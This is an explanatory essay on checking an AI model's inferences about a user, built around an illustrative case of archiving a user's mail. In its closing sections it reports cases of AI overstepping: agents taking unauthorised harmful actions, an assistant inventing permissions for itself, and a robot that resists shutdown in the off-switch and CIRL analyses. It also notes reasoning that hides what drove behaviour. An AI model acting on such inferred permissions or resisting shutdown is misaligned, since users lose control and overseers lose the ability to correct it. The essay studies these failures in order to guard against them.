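These figures describe cases in which both models are wrong. To estimate how many of the assistant's false claims a second model would accept, we also need to know how often the second model is wrong when the assistant is. If it is wrong in half of those cases and makes the same mistake as the assistant in 60% of that half, it accepts 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the false claims, as in the first row above. If Dana's record would mislead almost any model, the second model might be wrong in 90% of the cases and make the same mistake in five-sixths of that 90%, which gives the 75% in the second row.

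Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other differences, the researchers found that two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller comparison and 7 in the larger one. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

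Newer studies suggest that models also share assumptions about their users. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted the internal representation of the user from three models by different developers. In all three, the average user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, though only "well-intentioned" was a confident guess. Individual conversations moved the representation only slightly from this average. The average probably reflects the conversations used in the study, but a model that knows little about Dana and the model that checks it may both fall back on a similar default user.

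*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that most of the models tested reacted in the same way to a particular person. The team told 24 models from six families either that their user was a well-known AI researcher or that the user was an ordinary person, then asked them to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas. When told the user was the AI researcher, 22 of the 24 were less confident in their predictions, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount. Neither study measured mistakes about users' goals, so we don't know how often two models would misjudge Dana in the same way.

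Dana's friend can check for a shared default by asking the second model what a typical person wants done with old mail, without telling it anything about Dana. If it answers "archive it after a month", its later agreement with claim (2) is weak evidence of what Dana wants.

He can also estimate the likelihood ratio himself. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend checking a model that judges other models against known answers, and Dana's choices between statements supply some. She picked the assistant's version of a goal in six of 12 items. Suppose the second model agrees with the assistant on five of those six and on four of the six she rejected. The ratio is

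(5/6) / (4/6) = 1.25

Twelve items are too few for a precise estimate, and her choices are imperfect evidence of what she wants. But this result would be a reason not to assume a ratio of 3.

### Reading the model's representation of its user

Researchers with access to a model's internals can check the assistant's account in another way. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the user is a student. A simple probe calculates

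P(student | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The researchers choose *w* and *b* to fit conversations with users whose status they know, then test the probe on other conversations.

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were right 94–98% of the time on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues reported similar representations of users in several open-weight chatbots.

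A probe's accuracy needs a baseline, though. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same four attributes from the words and letter sequences in the conversations, without using a language model at all. This simple method was right 92–98% of the time, about as often as the probes. Garg expresses a probe's success as a share of the possible improvement over such a baseline:

(probe's accuracy − baseline) / (best possible accuracy − baseline)

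For gender, this gives (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, although a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. For education, the probe did slightly worse than the baseline. Language models had played users with a given attribute in these conversations, so the text revealed the attribute. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy does not show whether the chatbot represents its user.

Probes that learn from obvious cues can also fail in ordinary conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts in which the user stated an attribute outright. These probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on that same kind of conversation. A probe trained on messages like "I want my old mail archived" might therefore do badly when a model has to infer the same wish from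 Dana's clicks.

To test whether a representation influences what the model does, the researchers changed it. They had the model answer multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation. They then trained a small component to compress the activations into 128 numbers, and another to insert these numbers into a second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the conversation. They adjusted both until the second copy gave the same answers as the first. Changing the 128 numbers in a chosen direction changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. The representation therefore affects the model's output, but the changes were not very precise, since they also altered 37% of the answers about other attributes.

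This method is better at finding what the model's answers are based on than at catching false answers, because the researchers used the model's own answers as the training target. The 13 attributes included the user's intent, but only as "benign" or "adversarial", and none was as specific as wanting mail archived after 30 days.

Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, also added learned numbers to the activations of six models, which changed how readily the models relied on users' unverified claims. The experiment shows that researchers can control this reliance, but not how to read which goal a model has attributed to its user.

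A probe can answer only the question it was trained on, so some researchers have built tools for open-ended questions. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained one model to compress activations into a short list of concepts and another to answer questions from the list. In 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how language models work internally, introduced *natural language autoencoders*, in which one model describes a set of activations in words and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Such tools could perhaps describe a goal that nobody had listed beforehand. But they contain language models too, so their descriptions of Dana also need checking, however fluent they are.

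### Comparing the report with the representation

To judge a reading of a model's internals, researchers need to know what the model has inferred about its user, and they can't rely on what the model says alone. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, instead looked at the assumptions behind the model's answers. For instance, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that the user lives in Japan.

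Researchers trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, and tested it on real conversations with people who had given their gender in a survey. The decoder was right about the person's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. But its answers matched the model's assumptions 73% of the time. An accurate decoder should match those assumptions even when they are wrong, so the 73% measures the decoder better than the 61%.

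This part of the study covered only gender and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, because most of the requests the researchers tried pushed the model towards a particular answer. When they asked it for a story about the user, for example, the main character was almost always female.

Dana can look for such assumptions without access to activations. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) is based on the same idea, that an agent's visible choices can reveal which stored information about the user influenced them. She could ask her assistant to plan her Monday morning and see whether it sets aside time for old threads. If it does, even though she wants them all archived according to her profile, the profile doesn't fully describe what guides the assistant.

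Such gaps between a model's statements and its internal states occur. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small experiment posted on an online forum, found that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters represented the user's age but often failed to acknowledge it when asked. A model's visible reasoning can also leave out what influenced its behaviour. In the main experiments by Zhong and colleagues, Claude's behaviour changed with the user's identity, but its reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. The researchers could see only summaries of that reasoning, so the full text may have mentioned it more often. Still, if Dana's assistant explains its plan without mentioning a guess about her, such a guess may have shaped the plan.

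Other evidence suggests that what capable models say is fairly informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked models for estimates and decisions about the same cases, using 16 different prompts. For the most capable models, a single number per case could reconstruct the responses to all the prompts with high accuracy, and the probabilities the models stated in words were relatively good measures of that number. The study covered a limited set of decision problems, not users' goals, but it suggests a simple step to try before reading activations. Dana can ask the assistant how probable claim (2) is instead of asking it to justify the claim. An answer of 55% would be a useful warning, because her profile presents the claim as a fact. An answer of 95% would mainly show that the assistant is confident.

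Suppose Dana's assistant ran on a model whose internals were public, and somebody had trained a reliable probe for "wants old threads archived". If her profile contained that claim but the probe gave it a probability of 10%, the profile would differ from what the model represents, and her friend would have good reason to distrust the entry. If the probe gave 90%, the two would match, but both could still be wrong about Dana. The activations, like the assistant's report, contain no evidence about her beyond the record, so her choice of the newsletter rule would still be better evidence, even if the model confidently represented the opposite.

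Dana can't run this test if her assistant is a commercial product whose activations only the developer can see. Her friend could run the same record through a public model, but he would be reading that model's representation, not the assistant's. Holmov and colleagues transferred representations of users from one model to another. When the two models' views of the user differed, the transfer made the second model's view match the first's only 53–54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random transfer. Even a perfect reading wouldn't settle claim (3), since only Dana can give that permission.

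## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to act, ask or drop the goal

Dana's friend now has four results that bear on claim (2), that she wants the assistant to archive threads older than 30 days. A second model agreed with the claim, and Dana said yes to a leading question about it. But she picked a different statement from the list of five, and she kept more threads than the claim predicted in the last batch from her old mail program. To decide what the assistant should do, he has to turn these results into one probability and weigh it against the cost of a mistake and the cost of a question. (All the figures for Dana are again illustrative.)

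### Combining the results

For a goal *g* and two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂, the combined likelihood ratio is

P(E₁, E₂ | *g*) / P(E₁, E₂ | not *g*) = [P(E₁ | *g*) / P(E₁ | not *g*)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, *g*) / P(E₂ | E₁, not *g*)]

The last factor measures what E₂ adds for someone who already knows E₁. It equals the ordinary ratio for E₂ if the two are independent given the claim, meaning that knowing E₁ doesn't help predict E₂ either among people who have the goal or among people who don't. The friend can multiply the separate ratios only in that case.

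Suppose a hasty judge starts at even odds and looks only at the two results in favour. He gives the second model's result a ratio of 3 and Dana's "yes" a ratio of 4, as if people who want the archiving were four times as likely to say yes as people who don't. The odds become 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

Both ratios are too high. The second model's mistakes aren't independent of the assistant's, so the ratio for its agreement should be only 1.2, and the ratio for a "yes" to a leading question should be only 1.19. With these corrections, the same two results give a probability of 59%, and the two results against the claim lower it much further.

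| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1.00 | 50% |
| The second model agrees | 1.2 | 1.20 | 55% |
| Dana says yes to the leading question | 1.19 | 1.43 | 59% |
| She picks a different statement from the list | 0.375 | 0.54 | 35% |
| She keeps eight of the 20 held-out threads | 0.18 | 0.10 | 9% |

The table leaves out the archiving filter in Dana's old mail program. The filter had a ratio of 8 at the outset, when the alternative to claim (2) was that she didn't want old mail archived. The main alternative now is that she wants only newsletters archived, after looking through them. People who want that might be just as likely to set up a filter that shows them each thread first, so the filter hardly helps to decide between the two. "Not *g*" covers many goals, and evidence can lose its value once the friend knows which of them are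 serious alternatives.

### The thresholds

LookOut was a Microsoft program that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it opened the calendar, asked first or did nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived the probabilities at which such a program should switch from one response to another. He gave each response one value if the user has the goal and another if not, and chose the response with the highest expected value.

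A simpler version needs only three numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the inferred goal is right. Acting on it gains *b* if it is right and costs *c* if it is wrong. Asking costs *a*, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the user always answers correctly and the assistant then does what she wants, the expected values are

acting: *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

asking: *pb* − *a*

doing nothing: 0

Acting is better than asking when (1 − *p*)*c* < *a*, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − *a*/*c*. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* > *a*/*b*.

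Suppose that archiving a batch of threads is worth 1 to Dana if she wants it and −2 if she doesn't, because she then has to find and restore them. Asking her first is worth −0.2. The assistant should then archive the threads without asking if the probability that she wants it is above 1 − 0.2/2 = 90%, ask if it is between 20% and 90%, and do nothing if it is below 20%.

| Probability of claim (2) | Acting | Asking | Doing nothing | Best choice |
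|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% (hasty judge) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0 | Act |
| 59% (corrected ratios) | −0.24 | 0.39 | 0 | Ask |
| 9% (all four results) | −1.74 | −0.11 | 0 | Drop the claim |

If the assistant permanently deleted the threads instead of archiving them, the harm from a mistake might be 50. The confidence needed to act unasked would then rise to 1 − 0.2/50 = 99.6%, and none of the checks on Dana's goals could justify confidence close to that.

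The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that the threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when she is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise fixed confidence thresholds because they need retuning for every task and may not reflect what is at stake. Their method weighs the expected benefit of an answer against the effort it requires of the user. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

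### Which conclusions survive other figures

The friend made up or estimated most of these numbers, so he should check how much depends on them.

| Change | Probability of claim (2) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9% | Drop the claim |
| He starts at 75% instead of 50% | 22% | Ask |
| Dana sorted the 20 threads in five groups, so they have a ratio of 0.66 | 26% | Ask |
| He counts the old filter at its full ratio of 8 | 44% | Ask |
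| The second model is worth 3 and the "yes" 4 after all | 45% | Ask |
| He counts the filter at 8 and the threads at 0.66 | 74% | Ask |

None of these changes would justify archiving unasked. The case for dropping the claim without asking another question is weaker, since any one of several reasonable changes would reverse that conclusion.

The decision also depends on how much harm a wrong batch would do. At 9%, acting would be the best choice only if a wrong batch did Dana less than a tenth as much harm as a right one did her good. The hasty judge's decision to act is easier to overturn. Even at 92%, if the harm from a wrong batch were more than 2.6 instead of 2, the assistant should ask.

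So far, *b* and *c* describe a single batch, but claim (2) is a standing rule. If the assistant would follow it for 50 weeks without Dana noticing a mistake, *b* rises to 50 and *c* to 100, while the loss from asking one question stays at 0.2. The thresholds become 0.4% and 99.8%. Asking once about a standing rule is therefore worthwhile at almost any probability, though asking about every batch may not be. The assistant should remove claim (2) from Dana's profile and ask her about the newsletter rule, which has better support.

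The formula assumes a correct answer, so the assistant has to ask a good question. Before Dana said yes, claim (2) had a probability of 55%. Her "yes" raised it to 59%, and a "no" would have lowered it to 23%. If the assistant can't ask again, acting beats doing nothing only when *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*), which is 67% here. Both answers leave the probability below that, so the assistant should do nothing either way, and the leading question would have left Dana 0.2 worse off. Offering her the five statements at that point would have been better. If she had picked claim (2), its probability would have risen to 83% and the assistant could have archived the batch. The expected gain is about 0.25, which slightly outweighs the burden of asking.

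Sometimes the assistant can avoid the choice. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent act if one action suits every preference the user might have, and ask if each preference is achievable but no action suits them all. Dana's assistant could show her a list of old newsletters and archive the ones she ticks. This is what the newsletter rule calls for, and someone who wanted all her old mail archived would probably accept it as a start. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar for the whole week and let the user choose.

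### Why a high probability is not a permission

Claim (3), that Dana lets the assistant archive without asking her, isn't based on anything she said. Even if there were a 99% probability that she would enjoy never seeing another confirmation, the assistant still wouldn't have her permission.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help without waiting for a request, describes a decision model that separates what the user wants from what the user has permitted. The assistant keeps an estimate of what the user wants, which any evidence can change, and a ledger of permissions, which changes only when the software verifies that the user has given, altered or withdrawn consent. The assistant may choose only among the actions that the ledger permits, however valuable another action might be. If it doesn't know whether it has permission, it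 may still ask.

Dana's ledger contains no permission to archive without asking, so the assistant can't do so even at the hasty judge's 92%. Its best remaining choice is to ask, which is worth 0.72, compared with 0.77 for acting. On these figures, Dana loses 0.05 per batch because the assistant respects the limit, but if the judge's 92% is much too high, the limit leaves her much better off.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes asking for a missing fact ("Which of these two files do you mean?") from asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). An assistant that knows all the facts may still need to ask for permission.

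If an assistant could treat a high probability that the user has a goal as a substitute for consent, it would have an incentive to raise that probability by changing the user's goal. Fern and colleagues' model assumes that the assistant cannot do this, but a real assistant might.

### The case for presumed consent

A strict rule against acting without permission would make assistants tiresome. Users don't want to be asked before an assistant fixes an obvious typo in a draft, and people often act for each other without asking. A neighbour who sees water running under your door while you are on a plane may turn off the supply, and you would probably be annoyed if she didn't.

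The formulas support some of this. If undoing an unwanted action carries a loss of only 0.1 and asking a question carries a loss of 0.2, asking is never the best choice. In an emergency, the loss from asking may be large because the harm happens while the assistant waits. Once that loss, *a*, exceeds *bc*/(*b* + *c*), asking is not the best choice at any probability, and the assistant must choose between acting and doing nothing.

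People also seem to accept some actions that they didn't request. DelegationBench contains 12 pairs of scenarios in which the proposed action stays the same but only one of the two instructions asks for it. For example, an assistant might move a meeting after the user says "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or after the user merely asks for a report on calendar conflicts. Three computer-science students judged what the assistant should do. Their votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8% when the user hadn't requested the action, but a majority still favoured acting in eight of the 12 cases. The rates of acting fell much further, by 78 to 100 percentage points, for the ten language models that Pochampally tested. Three students can't represent users in general, and they weren't judging changes to their own calendars, but their answers are a reason not to assume that users will object to every unrequested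 action.

Presumed consent works only if the assistant can tell trivial matters from serious ones. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 91 pairs of tasks, with the tasks in each pair differing in whether an unauthorised action would directly harm anyone's safety or privacy. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. That difference could easily be chance, so the agents seem to have been hardly any more careful when harm was at stake.

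The argument for presumed consent also assumes that the user hasn't said otherwise. Suppose Dana's mailbox will start rejecting messages within the hour and she can't be reached. If she had never said anything about moving mail, the assistant could reasonably move a few old newsletters to the archive, tell her afterwards and offer to move them back. But she has told it never to move mail until she has seen the list, so it should leave the newsletters alone unless she has made an exception for emergencies.

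Even when the assistant may presume consent, it should record truthfully what happened, for example "Moved 12 newsletters because the mailbox was full; Dana was not asked." Writing "Dana allows archiving when the mailbox is full" would be another permission the assistant had given itself. The assistant couldn't presume consent for claim (3) anyway, because month-old mail is rarely urgent and Dana was there to be asked.

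### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

Thresholds describe what an assistant should do, but it may not follow them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason of its own to let a person stop it. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off. It aims only to benefit the person, but it doesn't know its plan's value to her, *U*.

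Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average over all the values the robot considers possible, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows *U* and stops the robot exactly when *U* is negative, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad. For Dana's assistant, *U* is 1 if she wants a batch archived and −2 if she doesn't. At 59%, waiting is worth 0.59 and the best alternative is doing nothing, which is worth 0, so Δ is 0.59. Δ falls to 0.15 at 92% and to zero at 100%. The game is the earlier decision with a question that has no downside (*a* = 0). The thresholds then become 0% and 100%, so the assistant should ask unless it is certain.

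The result changes if the person makes mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. If Dana wrongly blocked one good batch in ten but never approved a bad one, an assistant that was more than about 95% sure of her goal would expect better results from acting without waiting for her. The researchers conclude that an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, since the particular patterns in the original paper are usually unrealistic.

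*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more basic objection. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot serves a person whose goal it has to learn. Carey argues that the robot must be uncertain and must also have a correct model of what it is uncertain about. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe one is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the −50 as +54.

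Although the faulty robot doesn't know which of the two situations it is in, it believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it ignores any order to choose the safe action or to shut down. As a result, the person loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The other games can't make up for this because none of them is worth more than 2.

If the programmers instead make the robot shut down on command whatever it has calculated, the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. The average result is then 0.9, provided the robot can't bypass the button. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, and that the system has no incentive to remove.

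The two papers are compatible, since Carey accepts the theorem for robots with a correct model, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left model errors for future work. But the theorem's conditions are demanding. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system will accept shutdown under four conditions, including that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed.

An assistant can have the same fault as Carey's robot. Suppose Dana's assistant is unsure whether she wants threads archived after 30 days or after 60, but has never considered that she may want to see them first. If she stops a batch, it concludes that she prefers 60 days and keeps archiving threads older than that without showing them to her. However unsure it is about the number of days, it has no reason to show her the list. It is safer to put the confirmation step in the mail program, which can hold every archiving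 command until Dana clicks to confirm it, whatever the assistant believes about her.

Tests of current models are another reason not to leave the decision to the assistant. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms, once with a proposed action to judge and once as a task to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when it had to do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two forms differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why they asked less. But when a written policy settled what to do, the three models tested on such cases made the right decision at least 97% of the time. Dana should therefore get better results from "Show me the list before you move anything" than from "Ask me if you're unsure".

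### Warning signs

Dana can't run every check on every entry in her profile. These signs can help her choose where to start.

| Warning sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| The assistant cites its own summary, plan or profile | Find the first mention in the original messages and settings |
| A vague wish has become a precise rule | Split the rule into requirements and find out who introduced each |
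| The goal would suit almost anyone | See whether other users' profiles predict her behaviour just as well |
| Her only agreement is a "yes" to a leading question or a routine click | Ask an open question, then offer several plausible goals |
| All the supporting behaviour dates from after the assistant stepped in | Look at earlier behaviour, or at weeks with the assistant switched off |
| Several models or documents agree | Find out whether they rely on the same text or the same assumptions |
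| The assistant justifies an action by saying that she would approve | Look for a message or setting in which she did approve |
| The assistant can't undo the action | Recalculate the threshold with the full cost of a mistake, and ask |
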